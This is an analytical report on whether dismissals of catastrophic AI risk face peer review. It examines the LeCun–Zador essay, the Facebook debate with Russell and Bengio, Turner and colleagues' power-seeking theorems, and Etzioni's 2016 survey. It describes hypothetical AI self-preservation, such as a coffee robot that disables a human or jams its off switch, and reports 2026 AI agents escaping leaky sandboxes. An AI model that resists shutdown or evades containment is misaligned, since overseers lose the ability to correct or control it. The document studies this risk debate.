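# Whether dismissals of catastrophic AI risk ever face formal scientific review

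## What counts as a dismissal and what counts as scientific review

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of civilisation. Existential risk is the most extreme part of this, the chance that AI ends the human species or permanently ruins its prospects. The subject moved from a small academic circle into politics in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, said the world needed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Other prominent people, some of them leading AI researchers, confidently call the worry misguided, mostly in interviews, opinion pieces, talks and social media posts. They may be right, but that is a separate question from whether anyone qualified to find faults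 in their reasoning has had a proper chance to do so.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics have argued for existential risk from AI at book length, most famously in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and that the argument then spread to the press. It adds that critics of the argument also get plenty of room in the press, but hardly any have worked out their position rigorously in scholarly publications. Its examples are Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who questioned at a 2023 conference whether such worries deserve serious attention; Nick Clegg, a former British politician who was then Meta's president of global affairs; and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". The paper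 acknowledges exceptions and names one, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. The observation remains in the version published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, which reconstructs and tests three of the press arguments.

Their evidence for the asymmetry is a handful of quotations, and one of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so a count is useful. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, has 139 items in its bibliography. Sorting these by venue takes some judgement, but about 46 come from newspapers, magazines and news sites, 44 from blogs, forums and newsletters, and 11 from interviews, talks or podcasts. Only 13 are journal articles, conference papers or book chapters. Another 5 are preprints, which are papers posted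 online before peer review, and 20 are hard to place. These figures cover the whole debate over AI risk scepticism, not only the dismissals. The blogs include rebuttals, and the 13 scholarly items include Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and two articles by Seth Baum, who takes the danger seriously.

The earlier survey that Yampolskiy (2021) wrote alone, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, fits this pattern less neatly. Only about a quarter of its 140 references are blogs, magazine pieces, talks or organisations' web pages, although 31 are Yampolskiy's own publications, which inflates the scholarly share. Its scholarly entries show that sceptics have written for scholars, though not often and sometimes very briefly. Selmer Bringsjord called belief in runaway machine intelligence "logically brittle" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012, and two sceptical articles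 of three pages each appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine, in 2017.

Refereed work is scarce on both sides of the debate. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, repeat an older finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the whole debate. They searched two large indexes of scholarly journals in September 2024 and got 233 hits, of which they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers that deal mainly with existential risk from AI. They conclude that these papers make bold claims with thin support and tend to treat machines as if they were people. Supporters of the risk argument will dispute that, but Bareis and colleagues published it in a refereed journal, *AI and Ethics*, so critics of existential risk can get published there.

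### The argument under dispute

Swoboda and colleagues set out the standard case for catastrophic AI risk. Developers may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, and later superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Because it is hard to specify exactly what people want, such a system may pursue a goal its makers did not intend, as King Midas got the golden touch he wished for and then could not eat. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, gather resources, improve its abilities and protect the goal from change, because these all help it achieve the goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The system therefore resists when its makers notice the mistake and try to correct it or shut it down. If it has by then improved itself far beyond human ability, perhaps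 through a loop in which each version designs a better successor, it succeeds in resisting and people permanently lose control.

People could also cause a disaster using AI that never resists them, so an argument that AI will never rebel does not address this danger. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that they could easily turn an AI system for designing medicines into one that generates thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent.

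A dismissal of extinction risk does not necessarily rule out catastrophe, but loose vocabulary makes the difference easy to miss. "AI will not kill everyone" could be true even if AI helped a small group kill a hundred million people. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers in both camps switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without defining the terms, and prefer to keep "existential" mainly for extinction.

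### Four kinds of dismissal

A dismissal is a public claim that catastrophic AI risk is negligible, impossible or not worth attention. Calling the risk uncertain, or finding a flaw in one argument for it, is not a dismissal. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy draw a similar line between "denialism" and "skepticism", but their labels carry a judgement. Yampolskiy also defines denial as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus on AI risk, which settles by definition much of what the two sides dispute. This report uses "dismissal" to describe only how sure the speaker is.

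Yampolskiy sorts objections by subject into six groups, from priorities to ethics. Asking which step of the argument the speaker denies is more useful for judging evidence.

**Such AI will not arrive, or not soon.** One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" To support the claim that such AI will never arrive, a critic must either prove that machines cannot match people, or show that present methods have a ceiling and give some reason to think nobody will find better ones. The claim that it will not arrive soon needs a dated forecast, preferably from someone whose earlier forecasts came true. It also needs an estimate of how long it would take to make such AI safe, which speakers tend to leave out. If the safety work takes sixty years and AGI arrives in fifty,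 the work will finish too late even if it starts now. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make this point and quote Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on the old quip that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's better analogy is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Some dismissals hold that an AI would have no drive to harm anyone. Yampolskiy quotes Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, as saying that evolution gave humans their desire for resources and influence, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Mitchell similarly expects that a superintelligent system would care about human values. But the instrumental convergence thesis is about systems that nobody gave a desire for resources and influence, and its defenders agree that no sane engineer would add one. To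 answer them, critics could prove that goal-seeking systems do not pursue resources and influence under conditions that real systems will meet. Critics could also run experiments that give a capable system a goal and an easy way to avoid shutdown, and see whether the system uses it. They would still have to explain why the result should hold for much more capable systems.

**People would easily keep control.** Yampolskiy reports that he very often hears the reply "We can always just turn it off." He answers that computer viruses are a crude sort of hostile AI and that nobody can simply turn those off. The analogy is weaker than he allows, because people write viruses in order to spread them. It shows that off switches can fail, but gives little evidence of how often they would. Claims about control, like claims about aircraft or reactors, should be tested in trials. A hostile team should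 do its best to defeat the controls on systems as capable as those the claim is about. Theory can also help. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading informal and formal accounts of why AI might resist shutdown support fears of catastrophe. It concludes that a clearer view of the problem redirects the traditional arguments for existential risk and may weaken them, which is far from showing that people could always just turn AI off.

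**Attention to the risk is misplaced.** A speaker can make this claim without saying how large the danger is. Gebru regards talk of existential threat as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Clegg wanted full attention on the problems AI causes now. A respondent in the same *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* survey named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the more pressing danger. These are claims about people and institutions, so the evidence would come from social science. It would need to show whether money, laws or news coverage moved away from present harms as talk of extinction grew, and whether the talk caused the move. The critic would also need a view of how large the danger is, because a shift of attention towards a large danger may be a good thing. In her interview, Mitchell called the threat very unlikely and then complained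 that it takes the focus off more important things, a complaint that would be much weaker without the estimate.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has argued that doomsday scenarios in general depend on a long series of ifs, any one of which could fail. This is correct for a single scenario, so a critic can defeat the argument about runaway AI by refuting just one of its steps. But the point justifies confidently dismissing catastrophic AI risk only if someone has assigned defensible probabilities to the steps and ruled out other scenarios, such as deliberate misuse.

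### Longino's conditions

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, developed an account of what makes a claim trustworthy, beyond the reputation of the person who makes it, in her books of 1990 and 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, last revised in 2025) summarizes it. She starts from the premise that data alone never single out one theory. Suppose that people with more of some hormone behave differently. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino explains that this is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones regulate such things and are not mere by-products. Researchers rarely state such assumptions and often don't notice them, but other people do. Longino therefore locates objectivity in a community's habits of criticism, and she sets four conditions for those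 habits to work.

The community needs recognised venues for criticism. In 1989 two chemists announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop apparatus. Other physicists and chemists tried to repeat the experiment, failed, and reported their results at scientific meetings and in journals. Advocates of cold fusion remained convinced, but everyone else could compare the claim with the objections.

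Beliefs in the community must also shift over time in response to criticism, which Longino calls uptake. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on acid. After a new staining method revealed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients' stomachs, they changed their view of the cause and eventually prescribed different treatments. An author can also respond to criticism with a reasoned defence instead of conceding. Longino holds that researchers may keep an assumption that critics have shown to lack firm support, provided that they admit this and "withdraw excessive confidence". Critics can therefore show that a dismissal is too confident without refuting its conclusion.

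Scientific review also depends on shared public standards, including the aims of the research, its methods and its ethical rules. Toxicologists who study dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants, have to decide how to classify borderline tissue samples and how strong a statistical result must be before it counts. These choices can make the chemicals look more or less dangerous. If the researchers publish their rules, a critic can object to one or redo the analysis under a different one. Debates about AI risk mostly lack such rules. Nobody has established what would count as showing that a future system is harmless, so each side can reject the other's evidence as inadequate.

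The last condition is tempered equality of intellectual authority, which means that everyone's criticism deserves a hearing at first, and people lose that standing only if they fail to engage or to answer objections. In the mid-twentieth century, Barbara McClintock proposed that genes can move within chromosomes. According to her biographer Evelyn Fox Keller, colleagues found the idea implausible from the start because of values they shared. McClintock later won a Nobel Prize for it. Both camps in the AI debate are tempted to dismiss critics without hearing them. Some sceptics say that safety researchers cannot judge the risk because many of them do not write code. Yampolskiy classes most AI researchers as "Wrong Experts" because he considers building AI a different skill from securing it. Each remark may contain some truth, but neither is a reply to an argument.

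Longino also warns that a community's criticism will miss assumptions that all its members share, however good its procedures are, and that passing review may strengthen those assumptions. Her remedy is criticism from outside the community. If machine learning engineers all expect AI to remain a tool, and safety researchers all expect it to behave like an agent with goals, each group could review its own papers for decades without examining that disagreement.

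### Venues and the checks they apply

Formal review is a recognised procedure in which qualified people who did not make a claim examine its evidence, methods and assumptions, and can require changes or publish their criticism. The commonest form is peer review, in which referees judge a paper before publication. Venues differ a good deal in how much of this they provide. From weakest to strongest:

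| Check | Where it happens | What a critic can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Social media, personal blogs, keynotes, preprints | Reply, and hope that the speaker answers |
| An editor | Newspapers, magazines, broadcast interviews | Ask for cuts and corrections, usually without specialist knowledge |
| Referees | Journals, conferences with refereed papers | Demand changes or advise rejection, mostly in private |
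| Published comment and reply | Journal exchanges; symposia, in which invited critics discuss one work and its author responds | Attack the claim in print and get an answer on the record |
| Expert assessment | Panels that weigh a whole field's evidence | Dispute drafts and conclusions before the panel reports |

By this measure, at least 101 of the 139 items that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite come from the two weakest kinds of venue.

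The table ranks types of checks, not the merit of the work being checked. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lays out the argument for existential risk premise by premise, gives the reasons for believing each one, and then looks for flaws. She published it on the website of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and it is more careful than many refereed papers. Conversely, a medical journal's referees passed Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and the journal took twelve years to retract it. Peer review is a modest filter with known biases. Published exchange ranks above it because outsiders can read both the objection and the answer, whereas referees' reports usually go unpublished. Expert assessment belongs at the top only when the panel includes people who disagree, because Longino's warning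 would apply to a panel of like-minded experts.

Four questions follow for any particular dismissal:

1. What did the speaker claim? This means the kind of dismissal, the degree of confidence, and whether the subject was extinction or catastrophe more widely.
2. Who checked it, and at which level of the table?
3. Did the check cover the claim about risk? Referees may approve an experiment on a present-day system while the sentence about humanity's safety appears only in the press release, where no referee saw it.
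4. Was there uptake? A retraction counts, and so does a narrower claim, a lower estimate or a reasoned defence that meets the objection. Repeating the claim in the next interview does not.

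## A magazine essay by LeCun and Zador, and the Facebook argument that followed

On 26 September 2019, *Scientific American* published the opinion piece *Don't Fear the Terminator* on its blog network. Its authors were Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks. Several highly qualified critics answered them in public, starting the same day.

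LeCun and Zador argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two go together in humans, whose primate ancestors used their intelligence to rise in the group. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through natural selection, so they argue that it did not need one and that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. As evidence, they cite orangutans, which live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants, which form cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants do fight over mates, so they suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

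This is a narrower dismissal than the title suggests. LeCun and Zador expect people to turn AI into weapons and allow that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, so they do not rule out catastrophe. They call an accidental takeover unlikely, and they add, without argument, that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command".

A referee would probably have objected to the step from evolution to safety. Natural selection is one way to get a creature that tries to stay alive, but LeCun and Zador do not show that it is the only way. They define intelligence as the ability to use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis requires only that a system have a goal. They do not mention that thesis, which Bostrom had published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. They take the opposing case from two films,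 *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and name no researcher who has defended it.

An opinion editor can ask authors to address the strongest opposing arguments, but does not have to. Scientific American now prints a notice above the essay attributing the views to the author and "not necessarily" to the magazine, which gives readers fair warning that nobody at the magazine vouches for the claim.

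### The argument on Facebook

LeCun linked to the essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (Pace, 2019) preserves the comments on his post. Elliot Olds soon raised an objection missing from the essay. He wrote that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down because it cannot make money when it is off. He added that he had never seen LeCun address this directly.

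Stuart Russell then expressed the objection as a small Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice that lists the situations an agent can be in, its options in each, the chances of what happens next and the rewards. Russell's robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. Russell added that the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation".

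He was right about the robot in the example, but the mathematics does not settle whether real machines will be like it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked for LeCun's response, and LeCun gave five:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and you can turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it.
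3. They would have to be rather incompetent to leave out a way of adding new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appears, as education and laws do for humans.
4. Physics limits even the cleverest machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than you and can still kill you.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first will always win if it has similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

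These replies defend a different position from the essay's, which was that AI would have no drive for power. In the thread, LeCun wrote that he did understand instrumental convergence, but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them moronic objectives. His conclusion was the same, but his case for it now depended on how careful engineers would be.

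The idea in the fifth reply predates the essay. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun proposed the same specialised AI to destroy a malevolent general one, and finished with "Checkmate." LeCun had labelled that post as not really serious, so Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run an AI safety institute, did not address the idea. He answered the rest by saying that the worry had never been about malevolence. Three and a half years later, LeCun proposed the idea again without the label, and nobody in the thread asked for an example of a specialised machine defeating a more general adversary that was trying to survive.

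Zador raised a different objection to Russell's example. He asked why disabling the human would be the robot's best plan. People might retaliate, he argued, or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. If the robot were so powerful that retaliation did not matter, it would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Zador concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

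Russell replied that he had only said what was optimal in the MDP he had defined. He also pointed out that a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador therefore concedes a good deal with his force field, because the robot no longer kills people but they still lose control of it.

LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would build one when it would kill people. Russell answered that engineers build machines with the wrong objective all the time, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point, since a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable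 because the company had noticed the bad effects and fixed them.

The example partly supports each position. Capable people chose a bad objective and then corrected it. But Facebook's ranking software had no way to resist the correction, so its history cannot show what would happen with a system that could resist.

Bengio summed up the disagreement as whether people can handle the gap between what they want and what they tell a machine to do. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of closing that gap, while Russell would not accept such a risk to human existence. This is the only probability in the exchange, and it was Bengio's guess about other people's tolerance for risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people equals eight million expected deaths. LeCun commented on other parts of Bengio's summary but did not address the figure.

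### The coffee robot with numbers in it

Simple algebra shows what the two sides would have needed to find out. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from the thread.

The robot gets a reward R for delivering the coffee, and p is the probability that the human, if left alone, switches it off first. The robot's expected reward is (1 − p)R if it leaves the human alone and R if it disables the human. The difference is pR, so Russell's robot disables the human whenever p is above zero. LeCun's safeguard adds a penalty, L, for disabling anyone, and Zador's retaliation adds a probability, q, that people stop the robot after it attacks. The last column uses R = 100 points, p = 1%, L = 5 points and q = 5%.

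| Version | Robot disables the human | It does so only if | Leave alone / disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's | R | p is above zero | 99 / 100 |
| With LeCun's penalty | R − L | pR is greater than L | 99 / 95 |
| With Zador's retaliation | (1 − q)R | q is smaller than p | 99 / 95 |
| With both | (1 − q)R − L | (p − q)R is greater than L | 99 / 90 |

With these figures, either objection is enough to protect the human, and a penalty of just over one point would do. This counts in LeCun and Zador's favour, and Russell did not answer it by comparing their reasoning to doubting that two and two make four.

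The penalty needed to stop the robot from disabling the human grows quickly with the number of cups. Suppose the robot has to deliver a hundred cups, each worth R, and faces a 1% chance of permanent shutdown before each one. If it leaves the human alone, it delivers about 63 cups on average. If it disables the human at the start, it delivers all 100. The gain from disabling the human is about 37R, compared with 0.01R for a single cup, so the penalty has to be roughly 3,700 times larger. LeCun's first reply, that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, applies only to the single cup, and even then the robot presses the button before delivering it. For the longer task, he needs his second reply, about safeguards.

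Writing down a large penalty is easier than deciding what it should cover. If L applies only to hurting people and the robot can jam its off switch instead, the penalty for jamming is zero and the original result returns. Richard Mallah, another participant, made a similar point to Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who had asked why anyone would build a machine that does not share human values. He wrote that there are too many caveats to list and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right. Zador made a reasonable case that q is high for an ordinary robot. He accepted that it would not restrain an omnipotent one, and the argument for existential risk is about machines much closer to omnipotence than ordinary robots are.

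LeCun's optimism is therefore justified only if safeguards have very few gaps, even in systems able to search for them, while Russell's pessimism is justified only if gaps are common or hard to close in time. Neither gave an estimate or said how to get one. A referee could have asked Russell how often the structure of the coffee example appears in realistic tasks, and LeCun how often safety terms in existing systems fail and whether that rate falls or rises as systems become more capable.

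### The thread as a form of review

The thread did well on some of Longino's conditions for effective criticism. The critics were as able as any in the field, and they got replies to many of their points. An unknown commenter raised the central objection before Russell did, but LeCun answered it only after Bengio asked him to. There was also some uptake of the criticism. Zador agreed that giving machines the right values is important and unsolved. LeCun ended with a list of points both sides might accept: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought the two sides still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose bad objective people could not change. This describes the disagreement much better than anything in the essay.

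The participants had no shared standard of evidence. Russell offered a proof about a toy model, LeCun offered comparisons with cars, laws and the upbringing of children, and Zador appealed to what is common in nature. LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginning of a design for one, "we are arguing about the sex of angels." Russell answered that the problem arises for any system that gets better at pursuing a fixed objective, however it works inside. If it is too early to reason about such machines, it is also too early for LeCun's side to claim that a specialised defender will always beat them.

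LeCun wrote that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and again cited orangutans. In Russell's model there is no such difference, because a subgoal is worth exactly what it adds to the expected reward. An experiment could have tested whether trained systems nevertheless behave as LeCun said, but nobody proposed one.

Nobody had a duty to answer, either. LeCun said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that oil companies had become a near-existential threat through climate change without anyone designing them as one, and LeCun did not respond to that point. Russell in turn responded to the idea of defensive machines with a joke about the National Rifle Association, and Bengio had to guess what he meant. An editor of a published exchange could have asked both men to address those points.

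The essay's text also stayed the same, so a reader who finds it on the magazine's site will see nothing about the coffee robot or the agreement LeCun sought at the end of the argument. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) listed LeCun's five replies two weeks later and closed by asking how much effort to spend on a problem that "by many expert estimates" has almost no chance of occurring. It named none of these estimates, and the thread contained none.

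### A refereed answer to one part of the dispute

Part of the dispute did reach referees, through people who took the risk seriously. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites both the essay and the Facebook thread as sources of the view that fears about power-seeking AI come from treating machines like people. NeurIPS, a leading refereed machine learning conference, published the paper in 2021.

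Russell had shown that a goal can make disabling the human optimal, and Zador had replied that such cases are extremely rare. The theorems concern the share of possible goals for which, in a fixed environment, it is best to keep one's options open. The agent in the theorems follows an optimal policy, a rule that picks the best action in every situation for a given reward function. The reward function assigns a reward to each state of the environment.

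Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

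For example, suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A machine that has been shut down is stuck in one state, where the average reward is 1/2. A machine that can choose between two states has more power, because it can stay in the better one and get 2/3 on average.

The main proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a machine can end up in one of three states, including shutdown. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the three, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another end state makes it best to stay on. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and some functions that favour staying on are left over. If the rewards are random, shutdown is best one time in three, and that share shrinks as the number of other end states grows. The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man. A player who walks into a ghost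 gets one outcome, "game over", whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands. For most reward functions over the game's states, a policy that maximises long-run average reward avoids the ghost, even though most of those functions look nothing like the real scoring.

Turner and colleagues show that power, under this definition, can differ from what an optimal policy tends to choose. In one small environment, the action with more power, 3/4 against 2/3, is the best choice only a third of the time.

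The result weakens the essay's main argument because it shows that a tendency to avoid shutdown can follow from the structure of a task, without evolution, emotion or testosterone. It weakens Zador's claim much less, because he was talking about killing all humans. Avoiding shutdown is milder, and the force field he mentioned would be an example.

The theorems do little to refute LeCun's reply about safeguards. They count reward functions as if each rearrangement mattered equally, but engineers do not pick objectives at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking, but they do not prove that it is hard.

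The authors state other limits too. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, while most real tasks are only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. The authors only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They do not say when dangerous systems might become plausible, and they write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

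Alexander Turner later became a harsher critic of this line of work than LeCun had been. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the 2019 post in which he had presented an early version. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct, but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in AI training. Follow-up work dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. LeCun and Zador had claimed more in their essay, but nothing comparable happened to it.

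### LeCun's later papers

LeCun has since described the kind of AI he thinks people should build, which he expects to be safe. His fullest account is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he called a position paper and "not a technical nor scholarly paper in the traditional sense". He posted it on OpenReview, a website where many conferences referee papers and where readers can comment on them. It drew about a dozen comments, but an author doesn't have to change anything in response to such comments.

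In the paper, LeCun outlines a brain-inspired system and argues mostly that the design would lead to more capable AI. He also said, both there and in public talks about the paper, that such AI would be controllable and steerable. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, challenged this claim in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes thinks the design might lead to friendly, controllable machines, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem with what LeCun calls the intrinsic cost module. This built-in module determines which situations the machine finds good or bad, much as pain and hunger do for animals. It succeeds the "simple terms in the objective" that LeCun relied on in 2019, and Byrnes's objection is close to Mallah's. Byrnes published his criticism on a forum, so referees have reviewed neither it nor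 LeCun's claim that the AI would be controllable.

LeCun does not seem to have submitted the safety claim to peer review in any later paper, though he has repeated it in talks. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises one in which he said that future systems will be safe by construction because they will pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails. He also compared the risk to that of flying, but aircraft are not approved to carry passengers on the manufacturer's word alone.

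LeCun also thinks highly of peer review. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation printed in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he told the Google executive James Manyika that an unpublished advance is not research, "because you can fool yourself". He said peer review is imperfect and feels brutal, but can prevent that. He was defending open science and had technical advances in mind. Earlier in the conversation, he said that machines will without question match humans in every domain one day, and that even when AI systems are better than people at research, "we will still be their boss." The printed conversation has endnotes for many of its technical claims, but none for the claim that people will still be in charge.

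### Keynotes and interviews

Andrew Ng's best-known remark received less scrutiny than the essay. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google, and in 2015 he was chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese search company. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports an interview from February of that year in which he compared trying to prevent evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars, and said he worked on neither. He thought that machines might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but added "I don't know", and he saw no productive way to work on something so remote. The interviewer had asked whether he expected sentient AI in forty years, and noted that he did not answer.

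The comparison became part of his public talks. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he used it on stage at a technology conference in San Francisco in March 2016, and Stanford GSB (2017) quoted it the next year. At least in these short reports, the comparison no longer included his admission that he did not know the dates.

In March 2015, insideHPC (2015) published a description of a keynote in which Ng would "separate hype from reality" about deep learning, which people had linked to "evil killer robots". *Deep Learning* (Ng, 2016), in the proceedings of an academic conference on autonomous agents, has almost the same text. It is a one-paragraph abstract of an invited talk and gives no argument about killer robots that a referee could have checked, though a reader who saw it in a bibliography could mistake it for a refereed paper.

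Ng's argument depends on human-level AI being far off. LeCun could not use it because, according to Digital Watch's summary, he thinks human-level AI is possible within five to ten years. Two of the most prominent people who dismiss the danger therefore disagree about one of the main reasons for dismissing it, and interviews have never required either to address the other's view.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, gave a third reason in an interview with the French newspaper *Libération*. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, asked him whether he considered superintelligence an absurd concept. Jordan preferred to call it "a science-fiction term", and said that talk about it does great harm once it dominates public debate. He described many of the young people at AI companies who worry about it as naive and not really engineers. The interviewer pressed him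 on whether young researchers share the fear, but did not press him on how he knows that superintelligent machines will remain fictional.

LeCun's recent interviews are more emphatic than his old posts. In 2016 he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely". Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they were making some high school students depressed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October he told *Fortune* he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. He may have been describing his mood more than a probability, but readers can't tell from an interview.

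The same interview touched on evidence that did not exist in 2019. AI agents had recently gone rogue, and Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports LeCun's explanation that the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which engineers test software, had leaked. He may well be right that the incidents show poor containment rather than a will to escape. But in 2019 his main reply to Russell was that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes, and by his own account of these incidents, engineers had included safeguards that failed. The Facebook thread lacks data on how often safeguards fail and how capable the systems involved are. The companies' incident records would be a place to start looking for it.

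## Etzioni's 2016 poll of AI researchers

Unlike LeCun, Ng and Jordan, Oren Etzioni gave data for his dismissal. In 2016 he ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. He blamed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for a series of frightening headlines and thought the book relied on a poor survey, so he arranged his own. *MIT Technology Review* published the result on 20 September 2016 as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

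Etzioni wanted to correct the survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they had asked four groups of experts when machines would reach human level, how soon superintelligence would follow and what risks they saw. In his book, Bostrom combined the answers into a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Etzioni complained that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions (reprinted in Woord's *The Era of AI*). He was right to be suspicious of the sample. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, so they probably already thought it achievable, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI.

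Etzioni polled more eminent researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, elects as Fellows researchers who have made significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. In March 2016 it sent 193 Fellows an anonymous survey on his behalf. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty answered, a response rate of 41%.

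| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that, according to 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

### A question about dates, a headline about danger

Etzioni asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Two Fellows could both choose "more than 25 years" even if one expected a harmless machine in 2300 and the other a lethal one in 2045. Only the 20 who answered "never" had ruled out a threat from superintelligence, and even they might have feared a catastrophe from the misuse of weaker AI. The results don't show how worried the other 60 were.

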